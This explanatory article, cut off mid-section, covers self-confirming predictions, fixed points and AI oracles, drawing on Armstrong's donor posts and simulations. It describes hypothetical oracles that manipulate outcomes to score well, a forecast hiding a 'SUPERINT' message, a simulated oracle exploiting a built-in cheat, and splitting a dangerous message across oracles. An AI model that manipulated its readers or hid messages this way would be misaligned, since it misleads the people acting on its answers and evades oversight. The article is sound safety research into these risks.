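# Self-confirming predictions and fixed points in the AI alignment debate of 2018–2019, and their link to performative prediction

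## What a self-confirming prediction is

A self-confirming prediction is one that proves accurate after people have heard it and acted on it. Many authors use the older name "self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but a forecast about people can change what they do if they hear it. In 2018 and 2019 this effect became a point of dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Several writers argued that a machine rewarded only for accuracy could settle on predictions that come true because it made them, and that these predictions need not lead to good outcomes. From 2020 on, machine-learning researchers studied much the same feedback loop under the name "performative prediction".

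### The feedback function

Election forecasts are a familiar example. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that candidate A will win 55% of the vote. Some voters then move towards the likely winner (the bandwagon effect) and others towards the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe both effects in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, and note that researchers disagree about how strong each one is.

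If the newspaper prints a forecast p, A receives a share f(p) of the vote. The function f, called the feedback function, gives the outcome for every forecast the newspaper might print. The forecast is accurate when f(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point of f. On a graph, the fixed points lie where the curve of f meets the diagonal. The slope of f measures the forecast's influence, meaning how far the outcome moves when the forecast moves by one point. If voters ignore the newspaper, the slope is zero, and the newspaper is estimating a result that its forecast does not affect.

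The notation also covers events that either happen or don't, with p as the announced probability and f(p) as the probability of the event given that announcement. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup and defines a prediction as a fixed point if it equals the forecaster's belief after accounting for the announcement.

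Now suppose the pollster doesn't know f, and the same election repeats with the same voters. The pollster publishes the last result as the next forecast. Take f(p) = 30 + 0.5p, in percentage points, so that each extra point in the forecast raises A's vote share by half a point. The only fixed point is 60. A first forecast of 50 produces a result of 55, a forecast of 55 produces 57.5, and each round halves the remaining distance to 60.

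A stronger reaction could be f(p) = 1.5p − 30, cut off at 0 and 100 because vote shares can't go outside that range. Then 60 is still a fixed point, but each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.5 until the cutoff is reached.

| Round | Slope 0.5, first forecast 50 | Slope 1.5, first forecast 62 | Slope 1.5, first forecast 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 62 | 58 |
| 2 | 55 | 63 | 57 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
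| 4 | 58.8 | 66.8 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 59.7 | 75.2 | 44.8 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 94.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 100 | 0 |

The forecast keeps moving until it reaches 0% or 100%, and both are fixed points too. A pollster who starts at 62 ends up accurately forecasting a unanimous win for A, and one who starts at 58 ends up accurately forecasting that A gets no votes. The calculation doesn't use the share A would have won without a forecast. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made this point central to his 2019 post *Predicting perverse donors*, about a donor who adjusts a gift in response to a forecast of it. In the post, a predictor who keeps refining the forecast ends up wherever the feedback loop leads, whatever the background facts were.

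### When an accurate forecast exists

Brouwer's fixed point theorem implies that if f is continuous on a closed interval and its values stay inside that interval, it has at least one fixed point. Take a forecast that is a single number from 0 to 100. At a forecast of 0 the outcome can't be below 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal, where outcome equals forecast. At 100 the outcome can't exceed 100, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use the general version, which covers probabilities spread over any finite number of outcomes.

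By Banach's theorem, if the slope of f stays below some number L in size, with L less than 1, then f has exactly one fixed point, and repeated re-forecasting converges to it from any start. The fixed point is unique because if there were two, p and q, then f(p) and f(q) would be as far apart as p and q, yet they can be at most L times that distance apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness, and when it fails, an accurate forecast can exist that a pollster never reaches by correcting the last error. Suppose f(p) = 150 − 1.5p, again cut off at 0 and 100, so that voters rally to whoever trails. The only fixed point is 60, but a pollster who starts at 62 swings ever more widely around it and ends up alternating between forecasts of 0 and 100, wrong every time.

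Without continuity there may be no accurate forecast at all. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems of reasoning from inside the world one reasons about, describe a mapmaker who wants to draw the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and will build so as to prove it wrong. Whatever the mapmaker draws is false. (Game theory handles the same trouble in rock-paper-scissors by having each player choose at random, and Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar use of randomness for machines that reason about one another.)

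### The older debate

The phenomenon's usual name comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells the story of an invented bank, the Last National. The bank is sound and flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton's definition requires the belief to start out false, but afterwards the prophet can cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. In the terms used above, "the bank will survive" and "the bank will fail" are both fixed points, and the rumour moves everyone from the first to the second.

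Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, loosens the requirement that the belief be false to "false or arbitrary", because in many cases there was no settled fact beforehand for it to contradict. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. Biggs also adds a condition that Merton left implicit: at least some of the people involved must mistake the causal order and think their belief merely tracked the facts. The fixed points don't depend on this condition, since they would be the same even if voters fully understood f.

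Merton thought the pattern was unique to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, gives a counterexample. A physicist correctly predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth, given existing technology. An engineer who believes the prediction invents a way to deflect the asteroid. The theory belongs to physics, but what matters for Harel is that agents can act on the prediction and affect the event. The example also shows a limit of the feedback function f, which nobody could have written down in advance because the reaction was an invention.

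The asteroid forecast defeats itself. Merton called such cases "suicidal" prophecies and set them aside in a footnote, but they were the ones that worried economists. In the standard example, which Harel takes from the philosopher Roger Buck, an economist predicts a wheat glut and a fall in price, growers believe the forecast and plant something else, and the glut never arrives. If this happens generally, social scientists could predict the future correctly only by keeping their predictions private.

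Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered that worry with Brouwer's theorem. They assumed that a forecaster can make a correct prediction if it is kept private, and also knows how people will respond to a public one. A public prediction P is then correct if R(P) = P, where R is people's reaction function, the same function as f. If the price has a lower and an upper bound and R is continuous between them, such a P exists. An economist who allows for the growers' response can therefore announce a price that their response brings about. Herbert Simon published a similar argument for election forecasts in the same year.

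The proof is sound, so critics have attacked its assumptions, and Harel collects several of their objections. One is that vote shares are not continuous. In a town of ten voters, a candidate can win 60% or 70% but never 62.4%. Another is that newspapers round their figures. Both are true, but both probably matter little outside very small towns. If the number of voters is the only source of jumps, the best forecast misses by at most half a vote. Armstrong made the general point in reply to a commenter on the donor post, saying that unless the curve is extremely steep, a fixed point in the smooth model implies that a nearly accurate forecast exists when the real quantity moves in steps. The sociologist Richard Henshel's objection is harder to dismiss. Retailers charge $39.99 because many customers balk at $40, and a jump like that doesn't shrink as the number of people grows. Jordan (1980),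 in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole market under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that even when P exists, the forecaster might never find it, because doing so requires knowing every equation of the model, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild in which the price of a crop settles over successive seasons if the public forecasts are perfect but never reaches equilibrium if they are slightly off.

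Grunberg and Modigliani set out to refute the claim that public prediction of social events is impossible, and an existence proof was enough for that. They did not ask whether the forecast was good in any way other than being accurate. If R has several fixed points, each of them is a correct public prediction, whether the predicted price ruins the growers or feeds them. This matters in Palacio-Vera's own model, which contains "hermits" and "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be jammed. Trackers do the same as others, as depositors do in a bank run. In a population of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one isn't, because the announcement itself brings about the predicted outcome.

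### Oracles and the promise of honest scoring

For an economist in 1954, this was a methodological curiosity. It became a safety question once people proposed building very capable machines that would only make predictions. This literature calls such a system an oracle, meaning an AI that answers questions or makes predictions and takes no other action. The proposal goes back at least to papers by Armstrong and others in 2012 and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is appealing because a system that acts in the world needs goals, which its designers have to get right, whereas an oracle leaves humans to decide what to do with its answers. A good forecast of a drug trial or a harvest would still be very useful.

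Designers also seemed to have a ready-made objective for it, a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the announced probabilities and the outcome. S(p, q) is the average score of someone who announces p when the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as large as S(p, q) for every p, so that no other report scores higher on average than the truth. It is strictly proper if every other report scores lower. One strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule, whose score is twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who announces 70% averages 0.58, while one who announces 90% or 50% averages 0.50. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, and it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train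 large language models.

The promise holds only if q stays fixed while the forecaster picks p. The chance of rain doesn't depend on the forecast, but the way people vote may. When q is f(p), the forecast affects the probability being forecast, and some probabilities allow a higher expected score than others. Under the quadratic rule, an honest report of a 50% chance has an expected score of 0.5, while an honest report of a certainty scores 1. A forecaster with any influence over events can therefore gain by making them more certain, regardless of who benefits. An oracle has such influence when people read its answers and act on them.

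### From oracles to performative prediction

The main steps of the debate came close together:

- 2017–2018: Armstrong proposes the counterfactual oracle, which receives a score only on occasions when its answer was erased and nobody saw it. On those occasions the outcome can't depend on the answer, so the feedback function is flat and the scoring rule's promise holds again.
- February 2019: Demski and Garrabrant's survey appears, with the mapmaker and the contrary builders.
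- 2019: Armstrong's post on the perverse donor appears on LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the argument.
- June 2019: *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) redraws the counterfactual oracle as a diagram of causes and incentives, and concludes that the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies vanishes because the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.
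- October 2019: a short story about an imaginary forecasting machine, the Predict-O-Matic, sets off a run of replies, among them John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, dated 17 October.
- February 2020: Juan Perdomo and colleagues release the first paper on performative prediction.

Scott Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018), posted on 17 November, is a set of exercises on fixed point theorems, including Brouwer's and Banach's. They were meant as training for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent, and are part of the background to Garrabrant's survey with Demski. They are not on this list because they don't deal with forecasts that shift their own outcomes, and the dispute over self-confirming predictions doesn't depend on them.

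## The donor who reacts to the forecast

A rich donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and could afford to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing over the cheque, the donor asks the charity to forecast the size of the gift. If the charity forecasts £P, the slightly perverse donor tears up the cheque and writes a new one for £(P − 1). A forecast of £1,000,000 brings in £999,999, and a forecast of £999,999 brings in £999,998. The donor can't give less than nothing, so the only forecast that comes true is £0.

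Armstrong's 2019 post pairs this donor with a more generous one, who gives £(P + 1), up to a limit of £2,000,000. The only accurate forecast for the generous donor is therefore £2,000,000. Without a forecast, both donors would have given £1,000,000, and their responses to any given forecast differ by at most £2. Yet when the forecast is accurate, the charity gets nothing from the stingy donor and £2,000,000 from the generous one.

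Whether the donor gives £100 or a penny less than the forecast, £0 is the only accurate forecast. If the donor is also a regulator who can fine the charity, the accurate forecast is the largest possible fine. The size of the reduction does affect how quickly a forecaster reaches the accurate forecast. If a charity regularly meets donors like this and each time forecasts what the last one gave, it needs a million donors to get from £1,000,000 to £0 in steps of £1, and ten thousand in steps of £100.

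A commenter on the post asked why the charity's number counts as a prediction at all, and why the charity wouldn't name the largest possible P if the donor always pays P − 1. Armstrong agreed that anyone who wants the money would obviously forecast £2,000,000, collect £1,999,999 and be wrong by £1. But the forecaster in the example is rewarded only for accuracy, so it gives up £1,999,999 to eliminate a £1 error.

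### Missing forecasts and loose ones

Both donors follow continuous rules, so an accurate forecast must exist. Armstrong also describes a donor whose rule is discontinuous. This donor pays £(P + 1) for any forecast £P up to £1,999,999 and nothing for a higher one, so no forecast is accurate. There is also no accurate forecast for a donor who normally pays £(P − 1) but gives the maximum to anyone who forecasts less than £1.

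Another commenter pointed out that even when every forecast fails, some fail by more than others. The offended donor makes a modest forecast wrong by £1 and a greedy one wrong by about £2,000,000. The commenter suggested a donor who adds £1 to any forecast below a million and subtracts £1 from any forecast of a million or more, so that every forecast misses by exactly £1. This donor is fairly harmless. If a charity keeps forecasting the last gift, the gifts alternate between £1,000,000 and £999,999, close to the original cheque. That supports Armstrong's view that the lack of an accurate forecast isn't the big problem. The perverse donor does more damage, even though an accurate forecast exists in that case.

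Accepting any forecast within £1 of the truth does not reliably recover what the donor would have given without a forecast. With the perverse donor, every forecast from £0 to £2,000,000 passes, and their average is £1,000,000, exactly the amount on the original cheque. Armstrong argues that this match is a coincidence. The donor's rule doesn't use the amount on the original cheque, so if the cheque had been for £300,000, the same forecasts would pass and their average would still be £1,000,000. A small change to the rule can also change the average. If the donor subtracts £1 from forecasts below £50,000 and £2 from all others, only the forecasts below £50,000 pass, and their average is about £25,000.

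The post's title originally included the phrase "arbitrarily bad", and a third complaint in the comments was that any scenario can be made arbitrarily bad, so the label conveys little. That is partly fair, since the £2,000,000 is only the budget Armstrong gave the donor. But the label also covers a nontrivial claim, that what would have happened without a forecast puts no bound on the self-confirming outcome. Whatever the donor would have given, any other amount T in the range can be the only accurate forecast. This happens if the donor gives slightly more than any forecast below T and slightly less than any forecast above it, and no forecast has to miss by more than £1.

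Armstrong compares the donor with a game described in *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches*. Two players each name an amount between £0 and £1,000,000. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one pays the other 2p. The best reply to any amount above £0 is a penny less, since undercutting gives up a penny to gain 2p. This is the perverse donor's rule with a smaller step. Because each player can keep undercutting the other, the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone) is for both to name £0. The post recommends ignoring the equilibrium and naming £1,000,000 or a penny less.

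### How steep the reaction has to be

The donor and the game share an odd feature. The response moves by a full pound for each pound in the forecast, so the slope of the feedback function is exactly 1. Most people who hear a forecast of their own behaviour surely react less than that. The calculation that follows is not Armstrong's, but it uses the same donor with one change. Let the donor pay

1,000,000 + a(P − 1,000,000) − 1

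pounds, where a is the slope. With a = 1 this is the original donor. With a = 0 the donor knocks a pound off the cheque whatever the forecast. Setting the payment equal to P and solving gives P = 1,000,000 − 1/(1 − a), so the accurate forecast lies 1/(1 − a) pounds below a million.

| Slope a | Accurate forecast | Loss compared with the cheque |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £999,999 | £1 |
| 0.5 | £999,998 | £2 |
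| 0.9 | £999,990 | £10 |
| 0.99 | £999,900 | £100 |
| 0.999 | £999,000 | £1,000 |
| 0.999999 | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| 1 | £0 | £1,000,000 |

A donor who changes the gift by 90p for every £1 change in the forecast (a slope of 0.9) is remarkably suggestible, and a £1 step then costs the charity £10. For a £1 step to cost the charity the whole million, the slope has to be within a millionth of 1, or above it.

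The same reasoning covers reactions that aren't straight lines. Let b be the outcome without a forecast, and let d be how far the outcome moves from b when somebody forecasts b. Suppose the reaction's slope between b and the fixed point never exceeds a in size, with a below 1. If the fixed point lies a distance D from b, moving the forecast from b to the fixed point changes the outcome by at most aD. So D ≤ d + aD, which gives D ≤ d/(1 − a). The harm depends on the initial push d and on how much the slope amplifies it.

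When a is above 1, repeated forecasting moves away from the fixed point, as in the steeper election example. With a = 1.1, the three accurate forecasts are £0, £1,000,010 and £2,000,000. The middle one is almost the original cheque, but a charity that starts at £1,000,000 and keeps forecasting that the next gift will equal the last reaches zero after 121 rounds. With the original donor, this took a million rounds.

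Even with a moderate slope, a large push can move the self-confirming forecast far from the default. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), an earlier paper on the counterfactual oracle, gives an example with 26 fictional companies. When the public sees the forecast, a company's profit is 70% of its default profit (what it would otherwise have been) plus 60% of the forecast, so the slope is 0.6. A company with a default profit of 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle announces 6. The self-confirming forecast is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times the default profit, or 10.5 for this company. The push is 30% of the default, and the slope multiplies it by 2.5, which raises profits by 75%. That is a large effect, but far from an arbitrary one.

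Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle for these companies. Its error fell to zero in the rounds when nobody saw its forecast. Published forecasts stayed wrong, because the network still predicted 6 for a company that made 7.8 once the public had seen the forecast. A counterfactual oracle asked about the perverse donor would answer £1,000,000 and be off by a pound.

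Armstrong concedes in the donor post that the donor is implausible. Real donations usually result from deliberation among several people with a purpose in mind, and they don't swing with a forecast. Where forecasts do confirm themselves, notably in politics, Armstrong thinks the situation tends to be one that could already go either way, so the forecast only nudges events in a direction they might have taken anyway. On this view, the self-confirming outcome is usually close to what would have happened without a forecast. One exception is a forecast of the most undervalued share on a stock exchange, which would send buyers rushing to it.

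The point about knife-edges is less reassuring than the rest. If events could go either way, a small nudge can change the result a great deal, so the slope is steep there. Both results may have been possible all along, but the people affected could still care very much which one they get.

### Forecasts that prompt a new plan

Armstrong's more serious examples don't depend on a perverse character. In one, a company worth a million dollars makes a hundred thousand dollars a year. Its owner asks a capable AI to forecast next year's profit, and the answer is zero. The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen some major problem and that further work is pointless, and closes the company, so the profit is zero.

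The forecast could also be ten million dollars, ten times what the company is worth. The owner looks through the company's projects for anything that could explain this number. Most are solid and dull, but one is a huge gamble. Since nothing else could earn ten million, the owner cancels the others and puts all the money into the gamble, which succeeds with the extra funding. Armstrong counts a forecast as self-confirming if it equals the expected result, so the gamble only has to be worth ten million on average.

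This company doesn't meet the condition for the bound above. Zero and ten million are both accurate forecasts, so the slope can't stay below 1 between them. The owner might barely react to forecasts between $90,000 and $110,000, but somewhere between $90,000 and zero the reaction has to become steep, and here it probably jumps. Someone who had studied the effect of ordinary forecasts would find a slope near zero and wrongly conclude that the AI had no influence worth worrying about. Armstrong similarly argues that people expect the outcome with a forecast to resemble the outcome without one because they assume the forecast won't change behaviour much.

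The zero-profit case does depend on what the owner believes. The owner takes the forecast as evidence of a problem that exists regardless of the forecast, which is the mistaken causal order that Biggs described. An owner who understood that zero might be accurate only because it leads to closure could decide to stay open. That owner would have a different feedback function, and zero might not be a fixed point of it. Understanding helps less when other people's reactions also matter, since a shareholder who understands this may still want to sell before others do.

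*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a numerical example of a similar case. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. The answer affects how hard everyone works and how much money the startup receives. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. The slope of the actual chance of success as a function of the forecast is about 0.49 at 10% and 0.79 at 90%, but about 1.17 at 80%, so repeatedly correcting a forecast slightly off 80% moves it further away. If the oracle declines to answer, the startup has a 40% chance. A forecaster who starts from 40% and keeps correcting goes to 31% next and eventually settles at 10%. An honest search for a consistent forecast therefore cuts her chance of success by three quarters, even though a forecast of 90% would have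 been equally accurate.

Heitzig accepts the forecast's influence, since people consult an oracle to act on its answer. But an oracle with several accurate answers has to choose one, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use that choice. Heitzig proposes reporting a range by a rule fixed in advance. Under some conditions on how the founder reacts to ranges, the rule gives the interval between the no-forecast figure and the fixed point that repeated correction reaches, here 10% to 40%. A more even-handed version includes all the accurate answers and gives 10% to 90%, which is less useful to a founder deciding whether to quit her job. Heitzig also rejects the counterfactual answer of 40%, because it describes what would happen if nobody read the forecast, and the founder has read it.

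Armstrong's most exotic example is a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell SUPERINT when they are split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and each number is replaced by the letter at that place in the alphabet. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, and does so. The machine then earns exactly enough to make the forecast true in expectation, and Armstrong suggests that what it does afterwards might be bad. The forecasting AI only has to work out that this number would come true if announced, and need not be malicious or have the goal of creating a superintelligence.

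This requires an AI that can foresee how its reader will decode a number, and a reader who goes along with it. It's also the easiest of the examples to block, because rounding the number to £192 billion removes the message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose something similar with their "low-bandwidth oracle", which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. A fourteen-digit figure can take a hundred trillion values, while a short list leaves little room for hidden messages. But even a short list can include "zero". Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this design does worst on questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, and the company's profit is such a question.

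### Whether a predictor would find them

Armstrong thinks the danger depends on how self-confirming the exotic forecasts are compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the AI can explore far enough to find them. He is unsure how self-confirming they are, but nervous. It isn't reassuring that ordinary forecasts are nearly right, because in the donor example a £1 discrepancy at ordinary forecasts is enough to put the accurate one at the far end of the range. A forecast that leads people to build a machine powerful enough to make it true would be exactly right for almost any question.

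Armstrong is less worried about exploration, at least in simple systems. Without a good model of the world, a sequence predictor, which predicts the next observation in a series, may never represent how its own output affects what comes next. After years of standard stock market forecasts, it's unlikely to produce a highly manipulative one. One commenter thought this removed the problem, arguing that such a predictor can't produce self-reinforcing forecasts of a new kind because the sequence it learned from contains nothing like them.

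Armstrong answers that a predictor could learn gradually, because even ordinary forecasts change behaviour a little. A predictor rewarded for accuracy will come to favour whichever ordinary forecasts confirm themselves best, learning how people respond as it does so. Armstrong expects "zero profit, so the shareholders close the company" to become quite standard. Extreme manipulation would then extend what the system was already doing.

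How far this goes depends on how the system learns. With the original perverse donor, every forecast from £1 upwards misses by exactly £1, so a forecaster that tries slightly different numbers and keeps whichever scores better won't be led down from £1 million. With a slope of 0.9, the error shrinks steadily as the forecast approaches the accurate one, but the accurate one is only £10 away. In this family of donors, the further away the accurate forecast is, the less the score improves with each step towards it. With the original donor, a forecaster that simply repeats the last outcome moves down £1 every round, whether or not its score improves. Neither forecaster would jump from a forecast of $100,000 to a forecast of zero if the forecasts in between don't come true. To do that, a system needs to model the owner's reaction in advance or try very different forecasts.

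So gradual learning is most plausible where people react to small changes in a forecast and the record includes their reactions. In a companion post of 3 May 2019, *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong adds that people who use a predictor like this couldn't easily tell where it was heading, because finding the self-confirming forecasts requires understanding the structure of the world very well. He suggests asking the system for a second forecast that assumes nobody will see it, and comparing the two. For the perverse donor the forecasts would be £0 and £1,000,000, and the difference would show how much the announcement affected the donation.

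The commenter's objection assumes that a system can exploit only what its training data contained. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) lists four ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence without being trained to. One is generalisation from purely historical data. A system that learned to forecast from records it couldn't affect may carry that skill over to a setting where it can affect events. Another is that the system searches for the forecast with the highest expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to. Such a predictor could find the zero-profit forecast on its first day if its model of the owner were good enough. The other two are selection pressures such as economic competition, under which forecasters who happen to influence events in their own favour would outlast the others, and training methods that don't use gradients. The list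 doesn't include estimates of how likely each of these is, but it does mean that training only on historical data isn't enough to rule the problem out.

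## Four simulated predictors on one feedback curve

How a predictor learns affects which self-confirming forecast it ends at, if any. Armstrong tested this in 2019 by running four predictors on the same feedback curve for 10,000 rounds each. In each round, the predictor outputs a number x between −5 and 5, and its loss is the squared difference between x and the outcome. The outcome depends on x but not on earlier predictions.

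### The curve

The outcome is random. Its average is f(x), where

- f(x) = 2x + 2 if x is −1 or less,
- f(x) = x + 1 between −1 and 1,
- f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is 1 or more.

Solving f(x) = x gives two fixed points, −2 and 4. The outcome's standard deviation is 0 for forecasts x below −2.5, 1 from −2.5 to 1, and equal to x above 1, so high forecasts make the outcome harder to predict.

Armstrong added by hand a tiny region around 2.5 where the outcome always matches the forecast exactly. This region represents wireheading, the field's term for getting a perfect score by hacking the set-up or tricking a person, without doing the task. The profit figure that spelled SUPERINT would be an example.

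The expected loss is the squared gap between x and f(x), plus the square of the spread. The formulas give these values:

| Forecast | Average outcome | Spread | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 (cheating) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 3 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 5 | 30.4 |

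A forecast of 4 is right on average, but its loss is eight times that of a forecast of 0, which is off by 1 on average.

### The predictor that ignores its own influence

Armstrong calls the simplest design the deluded oracle. It starts with a random number and then predicts the average of all outcomes so far, as if its predictions did not affect them. In 1,000 runs, 69.3% converged to 4. The other 30.7% reached the lower limit of −5 and stayed there.

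The slopes explain this. Once the oracle has seen n outcomes, a new one moves the average by about 1/n of the gap between that outcome and the average. So the forecast drifts up wherever f(x) is above x and down wherever it is below. Near −2 the slope is 2, so a forecast of −1.9 leads to outcomes averaging −1.8, and a forecast of −2.1 leads to outcomes averaging −2.2. Either way the forecast moves further from −2. Near 4 the slope is −5/6, so a forecast of 4.3 leads to outcomes averaging about 3.7, which pull it back down.

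Runs that start above −2 climb to 4, and runs that start below it sink to the edge of the allowed range. Thirty percent of the starting range lies below −2, close to the 30.7% of runs that got stuck. The two figures needn't match exactly, because a single noisy outcome early in a run can move the running average across −2. At −5 the outcomes average −8, so the oracle's forecasts are too high by 3 on average, and without the limit they would fall forever.

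Armstrong also noticed that the runs ending at 4 had a lower loss early on than after they had converged. As the forecast rises from −2 to 4, the loss rises from 1 to 16. Each update corrects the average error but does not account for the growing spread that the oracle's higher forecasts cause.

### Would a steeper curve break it?

Armstrong says in a footnote that if the parabola had been steeper, 4 would no longer attract predictions and the result would be chaotic behaviour. This is true of a predictor that announces the latest outcome, as the pollster did with the contrary voters. Its predictions move away from 4 once the slope there is steeper than −1. Just past −1 they would alternate between two values, and on a pure parabola mathematical chaos begins at a slope of about −1.57.

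But the footnote is wrong for the deluded oracle, because that oracle announces an average. After n outcomes, the next one multiplies the forecast's distance from the fixed point by (n + a)/(n + 1), where a is the slope. If a is below 1, however negative, this factor lies between 0 and 1 once n is large enough, and the distance shrinks to zero. If a is above 1, the factor is always above 1 and the forecast moves away from the fixed point.

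The table shows both rules without noise on a straight line through 4 with slope −2.5, three times as steep as Armstrong's curve at that point. Both rules start at 4.4, and forecasts are capped at 5.

| Round | Announcing the latest outcome | Announcing the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.00 |

This holds for curves as well as straight lines. *On the convergence of a perturbed one dimensional Mann's process* (May, 2025) restates a theorem of Franks and Marzec that, for any continuous f that maps an interval into itself, the running average converges to a fixed point from every starting point.

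May extends the theorem to cases with errors, but only errors that die out over time. Armstrong's don't, since outcomes at 4 have the same spread of 4 in round 10,000 as in round 1. The relevant theory is stochastic approximation, which covers estimates that adjust to noisy data in ever smaller steps. Economists apply it to models like those described in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), where people forecast prices by continually updating a least-squares estimate, and their forecasts help determine the prices. Under certain conditions, this process converges to the equilibrium in which the forecasts are right. A running average is the simplest least-squares estimate. For Armstrong's oracle at 4, the usual approximation gives a remaining error of about 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

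Noise also makes the choice of rule matter even at the original slope of −5/6. At a prediction of 4, about one outcome in twenty falls below −2.5, where the spread is 0 and the curve leads directly to −5. A predictor that announced the latest outcome would almost certainly land there within 10,000 rounds and never leave.

Cherkashin, Farmer and Lloyd (2009), in *The Reality Game*, found a similar pattern in a betting game. Players bet on a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the share of the money bet on heads. Each player always splits their money in the same proportions, so over time wealth moves to those whose split fits the results. Cherkashin and colleagues note that this is equivalent to Bayesian updating. When the chance of heads is one minus the share bet on it (a slope of −1), the game settles at ½. With a slope of 0.5 at the midpoint it also settles there, but it was still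 some distance from ½ after 2,000 rounds. With a slope of 1.5 it ends at 0 or 1, depending on the first few tosses. They prove that convergence slows as the chance of heads gets closer to equalling the share bet on it.

Predicting the average of past outcomes has the same weakness. The distance to the fixed point shrinks roughly as n to the power −(1 − a), where n is the number of outcomes and a is the slope, so with a slope of 0.9 the oracle needs about a thousand times as many outcomes to halve it. At a slope of exactly 1, a charity that forecast the average of the perverse donors' past gifts would lower its forecast by only about £14 after a million gifts. Averaging doesn't move the fixed points, but it can make reaching one take extremely long.

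### Choosing from a list

The other two oracles without erasure allow for their influence in a crude way. They try every number on a list, record the loss that follows each, and then keep using the one with the lowest loss. The low-bandwidth oracle's list is the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It tries each about 90 times over the first 1,000 rounds, then announces the best one for the remaining 9,000.

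It picked −2 in 50.3% of the 1,000 runs and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an expected squared loss of 1, so chance in the trial rounds decides which one it picks. But a forecast of −2 is right on average, with noise around it, while a forecast of −3 always leads to an outcome of exactly −4, so it is never right.

The high-bandwidth oracle follows the same procedure with 101 numbers, spaced 0.1 apart. It tries each about ten times, finds that 2.5 has zero loss every time, and announces 2.5 from then on. If Armstrong had left out the cheating output, the oracle would nearly always have chosen −2.5, with a loss of 0.25. That isn't a fixed point either, since the outcome is always −3. A predictor that searches for the lowest loss while allowing for its own influence chooses the forecast that makes the outcome most predictable, whether or not that forecast comes true. The deluded oracle fails differently,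 ending at a forecast that does come true but has one of the worst losses on the curve.

Armstrong put the cheating output in the model, so the simulation is no evidence that real systems have one. The low-bandwidth oracle misses the cheat only because it chooses among whole numbers and the cheat is at 2.5. If the cheat were at 2, that oracle would find it too. A shorter list of allowed outputs is less likely to include a cheat, but an oracle choosing from it would exploit one just as readily if one were there. The losses at 2.4 and 2.6 are about 8.5 and 9.3, so a system that improved its forecast in small steps would get no hint of the cheat between them.

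Asking several limited oracles for parts of a longer answer can bring the danger back. According to the original paper on these designs, two oracles could each deliver half of a dangerous message if nobody can check the first half of an answer before getting the second.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong's remedy was an oracle from the same paper that answers as if nobody would read its answer. In the simulation, each round has a 1-in-10 chance of an erasure, which replaces the oracle's number with 0 before the world can react to it. The oracle is told when this happens. It learns by averaging outcomes, exactly as the deluded oracle does, but uses only the rounds with erasures.

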